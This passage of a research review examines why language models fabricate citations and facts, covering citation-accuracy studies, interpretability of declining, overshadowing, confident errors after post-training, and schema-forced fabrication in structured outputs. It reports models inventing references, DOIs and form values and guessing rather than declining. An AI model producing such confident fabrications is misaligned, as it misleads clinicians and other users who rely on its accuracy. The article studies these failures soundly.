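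Medical studies of ChatGPT-5 show a similar pattern but are hard to compare. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the model fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) in a test based on orthopaedic guidelines, and that fewer than half of its references were entirely correct. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, nine of them on a single emerging topic and none on established topics. The emerging topic also required the longest list, with 22 articles, and every fabricated reference came after the eleventh. List length may therefore have mattered as much as the newness of the topic.

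Accuracy per reference can also overstate how well a model cites a small field, because repeated citations of one real paper each count as correct. ChatGPT-5.3 gave the same review article for more than half of 15 topics in the treatment of open fractures, in which a broken bone is exposed through a wound. According to *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, this article was one of only four that the model reproduced without error, and it made up most of the references counted as fully correct. A model that can reproduce one paper on apps for body dysmorphic disorder could raise its score in the same way by citing it repeatedly. Counting each distinct paper only once would prevent this.

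### False references in published papers

Laboratory tests measure what a model writes, but authors can remove false references before they publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for the ones that remain by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

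Software first looked up each title in two large research indexes. GPT-4o-mini then filtered out news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. A final search on Google Scholar caught papers missing from the indexes. Even before ChatGPT, a small, steady share of references had no match, because of formatting errors and gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how far the unmatched share had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to language models, without labeling individual references as fabricated.

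| Collection | Main subjects | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 false references in 2025. The rates are far lower than in laboratory tests because authors find most references themselves and check at least some of the others. The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates.

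The rate of fabricated references in a field's published papers depends on the share of references that authors take from a model, the share of those that the model fabricated, and the share of fabricated ones that nobody catches. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that models are unreliable in that field. If 5% of a field's references come from a model, the model fabricates 10% of them, and 80% of the fabricated ones go uncaught, the published rate is 0.4%. A second field with half as much use of AI, twice the fabrication rate and the same share uncaught would also have a rate of 0.4%.

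Results for computer science suggest that how much researchers use AI matters a great deal. In Naser's test, the models did best on artificial intelligence, yet computer science has one of the highest rates of false references in published work. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use by running a detector of AI-written text on the abstracts of arXiv papers. Across subfields, estimated use correlated with the rate of false references at 0.441, so it accounts for about 19% of the variation. The link also held between individual papers. But the detector can only pick up AI used for writing, not for finding references, so the true influence of AI use could be larger or smaller. Differences in how well models cover each field may explain some of the remaining variation, but the data can't separate their effect from other causes.

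Authors also differ in how much they check references. In all four collections, papers with false references had senior authors who had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than the senior authors on similar papers. Reviewers and editors don't catch much of what authors miss. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, an estimated 85% of the false references remained in the published versions.

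These methods can't measure the fabrication rate in the smallest fields. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they left out references to any journal or conference that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, mainly to avoid false alarms about publications in other languages. The filter also removes false references that name an obscure journal, or one that the model invented. It would exclude a new journal that published the first trials of apps for body dysmorphic disorder, so the estimates would not include false references to that journal.

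## Half-known subjects: why a model answers instead of declining

A sparse literature explains why a model doesn't know a trial's title, but not why it makes one up instead of declining to answer. Many models do decline when a subject is completely unfamiliar. They are probably most likely to fabricate when they half know a subject, having learned its vocabulary and its researchers' names but not the particular works.

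Suppose the clinician asks a model without search for the first randomised trial of an app for each of three conditions. "Varnholt syndrome" doesn't exist, so the model has little relevant training data and will probably decline. Depression has a large literature, and its best-known trials may appear hundreds of times in the training data. The training data also includes plenty about body dysmorphic disorder, the therapy that such apps deliver and the psychologists who study the condition, so the model can easily write a convincing paper title even if it never learned a real one.

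The chain-rule identity for false answers shows why questions about body dysmorphic disorder are the dangerous case. The rates below are invented, and every guess is assumed to be wrong.

| Condition | Model lacks the title | Answers anyway | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt syndrome | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Depression | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The model is more likely to have the title for body dysmorphic disorder than for the invented syndrome, but it is also far more likely to answer instead of declining. Its errors about the real disorder are also harder to spot because they may name researchers and journals the clinician knows.

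The argument assumes that a model's tendency to answer depends on how familiar the subject is, as well as on whether the model has the fact. Researchers have tested this by examining what happens inside models.

### How a familiar name switches off declining

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany particular concepts, and worked out how these features affect one another and the output.

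One of their examples was the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the model continued a sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. In chats, features that promote declining are active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the default ones, and the model answers "basketball".

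The researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The same mechanism can produce a false reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. The known-name features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined once the researchers suppressed them enough. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

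These case studies cover a few prompts in one model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism is therefore only part of the explanation.

A later experiment with Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, supports the causal link. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks familiarity, and pushed the activity along it. A strong push towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known subjects, and a push towards "familiar" made it answer every question about obscure or invented ones. Without a push, familiarity predicted which questions the model declined about well-known subjects, but not about unfamiliar ones. A separate direction,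 later in the model's processing, could also stop it from declining without changing familiarity.

Some models carry the familiarity signal but hardly ever decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes. How widely activity spread inside the models distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the models declined only twice in 2,520 responses, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged declining, but the result suggests that a model can register that a subject is unfamiliar and still answer.

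Familiarity didn't guarantee correct answers either. Under strict grading, the smallest model was consistently correct on none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest was consistently correct on 19. The strict grader failed some answers only because they were cut short, and a more lenient grader raised these figures to 6 and 33. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won. Someone who checks only whether the model has the right person would miss this error.

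The type of fact also affects whether a model declines. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, using 15 relations between a subject and an attribute. Models answered more often when the relation was more linear, meaning that the model can get from any subject to its attribute with roughly the same simple calculation. The paper suggests that this calculation can produce an answer even for a name that refers to nobody. A model may therefore make up an answer about Varnholt syndrome, especially if the question asks for an attribute it can calculate this way.

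### Errors with and without a real association

When a model answers because the subject is familiar, its errors may draw on what it has learned about that subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors from ones that have little to do with the subject. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it uses a strong association, because Obama spent much of his career there. If it says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may just be naming a plausible American city.

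The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. After each wrong answer, they stopped information about the subject from reaching the later parts of the model and measured how much its predictions changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Many correct answers presumably fall below that average too, so some "unassociated" errors may rely on weaker associations.

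In Llama, the mix of answers depended strongly on the subject's popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

These are shares of all answers. Among errors alone, about 1% were associated in the lowest group and 29% in the highest.

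So nearly every error about the least popular subjects was a generic guess. This may not hold for the clinician's question. The experiment asked about particular people and things, so an obscure subject gave the model little more than an unfamiliar name. The clinician's question mentions a familiar disorder and kind of treatment, so the model could build a false title from strong associations even though the trial itself is obscure.

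The difference matters because many methods for detecting false answers rely on a model's internal activity. Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish Llama's errors from its correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.91–0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.58–0.69 for associated ones. Using the probability Llama assigned to its answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Such methods mainly detect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, and it does this in associated errors as well as in correct recall.

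After researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Refusal training can therefore reduce generic guesses while leaving most false answers about familiar subjects, and it also makes the model decline some questions it used to answer correctly.

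Testing whether models decline questions about subjects that don't exist can make the problem look easier than it is. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which studies training that keeps to what a model already knows, uses a test called UnknownBench. Its unanswerable questions contain false premises, invented concepts or made-up words in place of real nouns. Models trained with one method, Recall Rewrite, declined these questions much more reliably than models trained with the others. That is encouraging for questions like the one about Varnholt syndrome, but it doesn't show that a model will decline to name a trial in a field it half knows.

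### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

Associated errors can arise because a model has learned a similar, more common fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call it "overshadowing" when the common fact displaces a rarer one that shares some of its wording. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who wrote a different, much better-known paper on scaling laws. When they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as if it had been asked the more common question without the word "African".

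To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data in which they controlled how often each statement appeared. They calculated a relative error rate, *R*, by dividing how often a model gives the common answer to the rarer question by how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. The results followed the equation

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀).

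*P* is how many times more frequent the common statements are, and α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same amount to *R*, so going from 5:1 to 50:1 has the same effect as going from 10:1 to 100:1. This can't continue indefinitely, because *R* can't rise much above 1 if the model already recalls the common fact reliably.

*R* also rose with the logarithm of model size and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the words that distinguish the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven tokens, "singer", rules out the country's leader, so the ratio is 7, and a model answered "Kim Jong Un". For model size, Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more strongly and so merge rare facts into common patterns. Larger models don't necessarily fabricate more overall, because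 they also learn many more facts.

The researchers used the equations to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on artificial facts written in ordinary language, and the predictions had an average relative error of 8%. They couldn't test the equations on commercial models because the training data isn't public. The constants from these experiments therefore can't predict how often a commercial model will name the wrong trial.

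Overshadowing is still a plausible risk for the clinic. Requests for depression trials and body dysmorphic disorder trials can differ by only a few words, and the depression literature is far larger. The model might return the title of a well-known depression trial with the condition changed, or that trial's real DOI. Overshadowing depends on relative frequency, so it can affect even a fact that appears fairly often, whereas the singleton-rate bound concerns facts that appear only once.

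Sometimes the model still has the displaced fact but gives it too little weight. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the overlooked words, then favoured answers that depended on those words. On one set of questions, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 39.5% to 61.2% without further training.

### How post-training makes errors more confident

Post-training can teach a model to decline, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it can also make the remaining errors more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five open models before and after post-training. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 95%.

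Before post-training, the models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. Afterwards they made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. This was partly because the models gave more confident answers, but the share of those answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%. The chat format accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers gave three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the originals, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals had.

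These errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. That fits the idea that models are most likely to fabricate details about half-known subjects, although the range is wide and page views are an imperfect measure of how much a model's training data covers a subject.

Huang and colleagues also measured how highly the model ranked the correct answer when it was confidently wrong. In Mistral-7B, the first token of the correct answer was the top candidate in about 4% of confident errors, compared with 94% of confident correct answers. In more than 35% of the errors, that token ranked below 50th. Classifiers trained on earlier stages of processing didn't find the correct answer either. These errors therefore differ from the failures of recall in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, where models often completed the right answer once they had its first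 token. Mistral-7B has more than 30,000 tokens to choose from, though, so a token in 50th place is still far more likely than most. The model may retain weak information about the answer that doesn't show in its first few choices.

Asking again doesn't reliably expose these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, the same false answer kept returning in 68.4% of cases. Varying answers, like the three different birthdays Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3, give a clinician good reason to suspect a guess, but if the model gives the same false trial title each time, the repetition looks like confirmation.

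Preference training may contribute to this confidence. It shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The usual formula always rewards a wider gap, so the model can keep becoming more confident without learning new facts. In Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight. With a cap on the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes. This is good evidence that the formula can increase confident errors, but the cap made only a 2% difference after one pass, so the effect may be small in shorter training. Benchmarks that reward guessing may add to the overconfidence, according to Jackson and colleagues.

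### Knowledge and abstention in the newest models

As models improve, they recognise more subjects, but their knowledge of the details doesn't improve as quickly. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of random subjects from Wikidata, including three specific facts about each. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. When models with 8–32 billion parameters answered rather than abstained, 55% of their answers failed to match the subject at all, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. The share of facts that were wrong or missing fell less, from about 52% to 27%. About 40% of the commercial models' answers had exactly one wrong or missing fact. Because the benchmark counts omissions as errors, the fabrication rate is lower than these figures suggest.

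Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each recognisably described the subject on 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and described the wrong thing on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described the wrong thing on 58.7%.

A simple calculation shows why knowledge and abstention can vary separately. Suppose a language model answers a share *k* of questions correctly, gives wrong answers to a share *a* of the rest, and declines the others. Its accuracy is *k*, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is *a*, and its net score is *k* − (1 − *k*)*a*. More knowledge raises *k*, but *a* depends on whether the model declines when it lacks an answer, provided the output format allows it. A model with little knowledge can have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. On the current edition of the test,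 Artificial Analysis lists the tiny LFM3-1.7B as having the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, just behind the two Gemini 4 models.

The same separation appears between successive versions of one model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 but also had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The table gives these rates as shares of all questions and includes Fable 5.2's result on the newer edition, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The "Neither" column covers abstentions and partial answers.

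| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer edition) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 got 1.8% more of the questions right than Fable 5 and 1.8% more wrong. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

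Half-known subjects could explain this pattern. Suppose further training makes 100 unfamiliar subjects seem familiar to the model but teaches it the requested fact for only 50 of them. If the model now answers all 100 questions instead of declining, it gives 50 more right answers and 50 more wrong ones. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because a change in post-training could also have made the model more willing to guess.

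The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Fable 5.2 is both more accurate and less often wrong than Fable 5.1, even on a harder set of questions. Net scores have also risen rapidly over the past year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, while on a later list from Artificial Analysis GPT-6 Astra led with 44. On both lists, the model with the best net score was not the most accurate. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first on net score because of its low hallucination rate, but Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the later list.

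Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tie only if the penalty for an error is one point. If the penalty is three points, as it might be for a false DOI in the clinic's case, Fable 5 scores higher even though it gives slightly fewer correct answers.

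## Format pressure: how a required field removes the option to abstain

A model that would decline to answer in a chat may have no way to do so when filling in a form. When a program will read the answer, developers usually ask for JSON, a text format of named fields and values. They describe the fields in a schema, which sets each value's type and which entries are valid. Using a model to fill these fields from a document is called structured extraction. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, gives the example of extracting a research paper's title, authors, abstract and keywords.

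Suppose the clinician pastes in a trial report, and the clinic's form has this schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title": {"type": "string"},
    "year": {"type": "integer"},
    "doi": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^10\\."},
    "sentiment": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["positive", "mixed", "negative"]},
    "side_effects": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"},
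                     "minItems": 1}
  },
  "required": ["title", "year", "doi", "sentiment", "side_effects"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "sentiment" field records how participants felt about the app. The last setting forbids extra fields, so the model can't add a note. The report gives the title and year, but it has no DOI and doesn't mention side effects or participants' opinions.

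### Which honest answers a schema permits

| Setting | Valid entries | Honest entry if the report has no value |
|---|---|---|
| Text (string) | Any text | "Not stated", or an empty string |
| Whole number (integer) | Any whole number | None |
| Pattern | Text of a set shape, here starting with "10." | None |
| Closed list (enum) | Only the listed values | None, unless the list includes one such as "not stated" |
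| Minimum item count (minItems) | A list with at least that many entries | "None mentioned", if the entries are free text |

Free text is the safest of these field types because it can hold a disclaimer. On Usman's support-ticket form, GPT-5.5 used the text field to say that no quotation was available, but still picked a mood from the closed list. A disclaimer can still cause errors, since a program may store "Not stated" as the title of a paper.

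Numbers are worse because even if a developer decides that 0 means "unknown", any program not written for that convention will read 0 as a year. The DOI pattern would accept "10.0000/not-stated", which a person would understand but a program would try to look up. Removing the minimum item count would let the model return an empty list of side effects, but the clinician couldn't tell whether the trial found none or the report didn't discuss them.

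A required field can contain null, JSON's marker for no value, if its type allows it. The "required" setting determines only whether the field must appear. Because this setting and the type are separate, there are four combinations.

| | Null not accepted | Null accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The model must enter a value | The model may enter null |
| Optional | The model may leave the field out | The model may do either |

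Google's *Structured outputs* has two versions of an example in which the model must extract a cookie recipe that gives a baking time but no preparation time. In the Python version, the preparation time field is required but can be null. In the version for direct web requests, the field can't be null, but the model can leave it out, as it does in the sample answer.

A field's settings can also conflict. OpenAI requires developers to list every field as required, and recommends allowing null where a value is optional. In its example, the type of a temperature unit can be text or null, but the list of allowed values contains only F and C. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to satisfy both settings, so null isn't valid. Software doesn't always apply the standard strictly, though. In *Property value in structured output can be null*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, NiceWaffel showed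 a required integer field that came back as null when its description included an instruction to return null.

### Three sources of pressure

Pressure to fill a field can come from the decoder, from the model's training, or from the instructions and checks around the model.

In constrained decoding, the decoder, which is the software that picks each token, blocks every token that would break the schema. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues explain in *ExtractBench* (2026) that the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens can come next. After the label "year", for example, the grammar allows a whole number but not the words "not stated", however probable the model makes them. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this method "grammar-constrained sampling".

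The grammar applies only to the final output. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude can still reason freely before it answers, so it can work out that the report has no DOI and still have to enter one.

Training can push a model to fill a required field even when the decoder allows it to abstain. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat the format as a hard constraint and abstention as a soft preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. Usman inferred this from how finished models behave and didn't run training experiments. Developers do train models to follow schemas. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models fill schemas from images such as menus and charts, then trained models on the task with example answers and reinforcement learning. This raised schema compliance by up to 20% and field accuracy by up to 13%, so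 training for format doesn't necessarily make the content worse.

A valid output can still be wrong. The strongest models Feng and colleagues tested followed the schema more than 95% of the time, but at most about 19% of their outputs were fully correct. A program can check validity without the source, but checking accuracy requires the source or a correct answer. A reward based only on validity would give full credit for any of the clinic's three sentiment labels and none for a refusal, so it would favour guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does.

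Instructions and checks add pressure from outside the model. A prompt may include an instruction to complete every field, and Anthropic automatically adds a prompt that explains the expected format. Some systems also use a validator, a program that rejects incomplete output and prompts the model again. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether all required fields are present, whether each value appears in the input, and whether it follows the schema's rules. If a check fails, the system sends the model a description of the error and prompts it to try again.

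The check for missing fields encourages a model to fill them, while the check against the input discourages it from inventing values. In one of Shrimal and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a product's sales in Italy without naming a period. The assistant asks for one and suggests "MTD" (month to date) among other options. A baseline system without these checks enters "MTD" as if the user had chosen it, while the full system returns nothing. Searching the conversation for the value wouldn't catch this error, because "MTD" appears there.

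Setting a minimum list length can create different kinds of pressure depending on the vendor. OpenAI's decoder can enforce a minimum of three entries, but Anthropic's supports a minimum of only 0 or 1. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries move a higher minimum into the field's description, where it becomes an instruction, and some then check the response.

### How blocking turns doubt into an answer

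The middle column shows invented probabilities for the model's answers in the sentiment field when its output is unconstrained. The example assumes that each answer begins with a different token.

| Entry | Free choice | "Not stated" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.70 | 0 |
| Positive | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The three labels have a total probability of 0.30, so once the decoder blocks "not stated", it divides each label's probability by 0.30 to make them add up to 1. The report doesn't mention participants' opinions, so any of the three labels would be a fabrication. The fabrication rate therefore rises from 30% to 100%, although the model has the same information. If the decoder always picked the most likely token instead of sampling, the rate would rise from 0% to 100%.

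Neither the finished form nor the rescaled probabilities show the lost 0.70. If the model had given "not stated" a probability of 0.98 and "positive" 0.01, blocking "not stated" would raise "positive" to 0.50.

A validator that rejects "not stated" and triggers a retry produces the same result more slowly. If the model's attempts are independent, the chance that it has entered a label is 30% after one attempt, 66% after three and 97% after ten. The accepted labels still split 40:40:20. In practice, an error message that names the missing field would probably make the model enter a label sooner.

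This arithmetic assumes that constrained decoding changes only which tokens are available. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a complex grammar may also make a model less able to attend to the document. When they switched from a schema in the prompt to constrained decoding, GPT-5's share of correct fields on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. But GPT-5.2's share on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, so the evidence for a general loss of accuracy is mixed.

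### Why blocking one token at a time matters

The decoder checks only whether the next token could begin or continue a valid answer, and this can produce a different result from comparing complete answers. Suppose the clinic replaces its list of side effects with a choice between "some side effects" and "no side effects". Without this restriction, the model would output "no information" 70% of the time.

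| Answer | Free choice | Choosing among whole valid answers | Blocking one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Some side effects | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| No side effects | 10% | 33% | 80% |

"No information" and "no side effects" both start with "no", so that first word gets their combined probability of 80%. The decoder allows "no" because a valid answer can start with it, but then blocks "information", leaving "side effects" as the only continuation. The model's uncertainty becomes a false statement that the app is safe, which was originally its least likely answer. A validator that rejected whole answers and had the model try again would produce the third column instead.

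How often this happens depends on the wording of the labels and how the model splits them into tokens. Listing the valid labels in the prompt should reduce the problem, because the model will then give less probability to invalid answers.

A forced entry can also influence later ones. If the decoder has made the model choose "positive", a later field for a typical participant comment will probably contain a favourable one. OpenAI produces fields in the order of the schema, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced the same for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer places an optional "notes" field first so that Claude can record what the report leaves out, Claude will still fill in the required fields before writing the notes.

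### What vendors tell developers about missing information

OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema it is given, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to that schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in such cases. The warning applies more clearly to a shopping list pasted into the clinic's form than to a trial report that lacks only a DOI. The instruction to return empty values also can't help when the schema doesn't allow a field to be empty, as with the clinic's sentiment field.

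Even when a schema permits empty values, telling a model to leave fields empty may not stop it from inventing data. *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes GPT-5.2 filling in an invoice form from empty input, despite an instruction to leave the fields at their default values. The developers saw this in OpenAI's online testing tool but couldn't reproduce it through the API, so it is weak evidence of a general problem.

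OpenAI also says that developers needn't worry about missing fields or entries that aren't on a closed list. This guarantee covers only the form of the output, since "positive" is a valid entry whether or not the report supports it.

Anthropic gives a similar guarantee. Its section on invalid outputs covers safety refusals, responses that reach the length limit and errors in capitalisation, but not invented values. In one example, Claude has to extract data from an invoice that contains only a number, a date and a total, but the schema requires the customer's name. Claude could enter an empty string because the field is free text, but the schema contains no instruction to do so.

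Anthropic's technical limits also restrict how many fields can let the model abstain. A request can include at most 24 optional fields and 16 that accept more than one type, such as a number or null. Such fields make the grammar much more complex, so Anthropic advises developers to make fields required where possible. On a form with 50 number fields, at least ten would have to be both required and unable to accept null. A closed list that includes "not stated" doesn't count towards either limit.

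Developers who use structured outputs also can't use Anthropic's citations feature, which links statements to passages in the source, because the links don't fit into the schema. The clinician would therefore have to search the whole report to discover that it doesn't support an entry.

In a tool call, a model fills in the values that another program needs. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, if a required value is missing, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice and ask for it, while Claude Sonnet may guess. For example, if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude might enter New York. Anthropic's *Define tools* includes a similar warning about Haiku models. A model can avoid guessing by asking the user for the value instead of calling the tool, unless the developer requires a tool call.

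Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends strict mode, which uses constrained decoding, when Claude invents parameters that aren't in the schema or values outside a closed list. Strict mode wouldn't prevent the guess of New York, because New York is a valid place name.

Google's recipe example is the clearest one for developers to copy, because the sample answer leaves out a value that the text doesn't give. Google has also added null to the types developers can use in Gemini schemas.

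### Is the schema's author to blame?

One objection is that whoever wrote the schema is at fault. The clinic's form offers three opinions and no way to record that the report doesn't mention any. A person filling in the same required menu on a website would also have to pick something. Shrimal and colleagues also connect hallucination to schema design, arguing that developers write schemas for other developers and conventional software, which leaves ambiguities and gaps that lead models to hallucinate.

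The objection that the schema is to blame is largely right under constrained decoding, because the model can't give an honest answer if the schema doesn't contain one. But when the schema is only part of the prompt, the model can still decline. Usman found that, given the same schema, some models invented the entries and others refused in ordinary prose. In the support-ticket test, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The schema can't explain these differences. Some models also invented values when the schema did offer an honest entry, and the schema's author is hardly to blame for those.

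If the model refuses in prose, though, a program that expects the form will treat the response as a failure. Vendors could reduce this problem by adding a signal for missing information, similar to those they already use for safety refusals. OpenAI reports safety refusals in a separate field outside the schema, and Anthropic lets the refusal message override the schema and marks the response as a refusal. The clinic's software could then distinguish a report without a DOI from a technical fault.

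Vendors also influence the schemas that developers write. Anthropic's Java library marks every field as required, even those the developer has labeled optional. A developer at the clinic could therefore label the DOI optional and still end up with a form that requires one.

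## Experiments on forms, quotas and forced choices

To show that a form causes fabrication, an experiment has to change only the answer format and keep the input and question fixed. Usman did this in PhantomFill, which asked thirteen models questions they could not answer from the input.

### One question in three formats

The main inputs were 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, parenting and city planning. Each post came with its number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and the question was how people had reacted. Usman counted any specific claim about people's opinions as a fabrication.

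Each model answered in three formats. In the first, it wrote two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a JSON form in which every field accepted an escape value, either null or "insufficient evidence". The third format was a form with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. Only the prose answers needed a judge, and Usman used a language model. A second judge from a different model family agreed with the first on 93% of the answers.

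| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
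| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which fabricated details in one of 40 prose answers, none of the forms with escape values and all 40 forms without them. The 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for forms without escape values, so chance can't explain the difference.

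The results for the other twelve models give much weaker support to the claim that forms cause fabrication. The nine open models, which come last in the table, already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers on average, so the strictest form could raise that average by at most 9 points. Among these nine, only Gemma 4 e4B's rate rose by more than 20 points. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often on the forms than in prose, and Haiku fabricated nothing on the strictest form because it refused to fill it in.

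Eight of the nine open models nearly always ignored the escape values. The exception was Gemma 4 26B, which avoided fabrication on 40% of the forms that had them and did better there than in prose, so Usman's conclusion that all nine ignored them is too strong. Escape values can also increase fabrication. Haiku refused every form without them, but when they were included, it filled in the form and fabricated 58% of the time. Perhaps the escape values made the form look like one that Haiku could reasonably complete.

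### When software enforces the form

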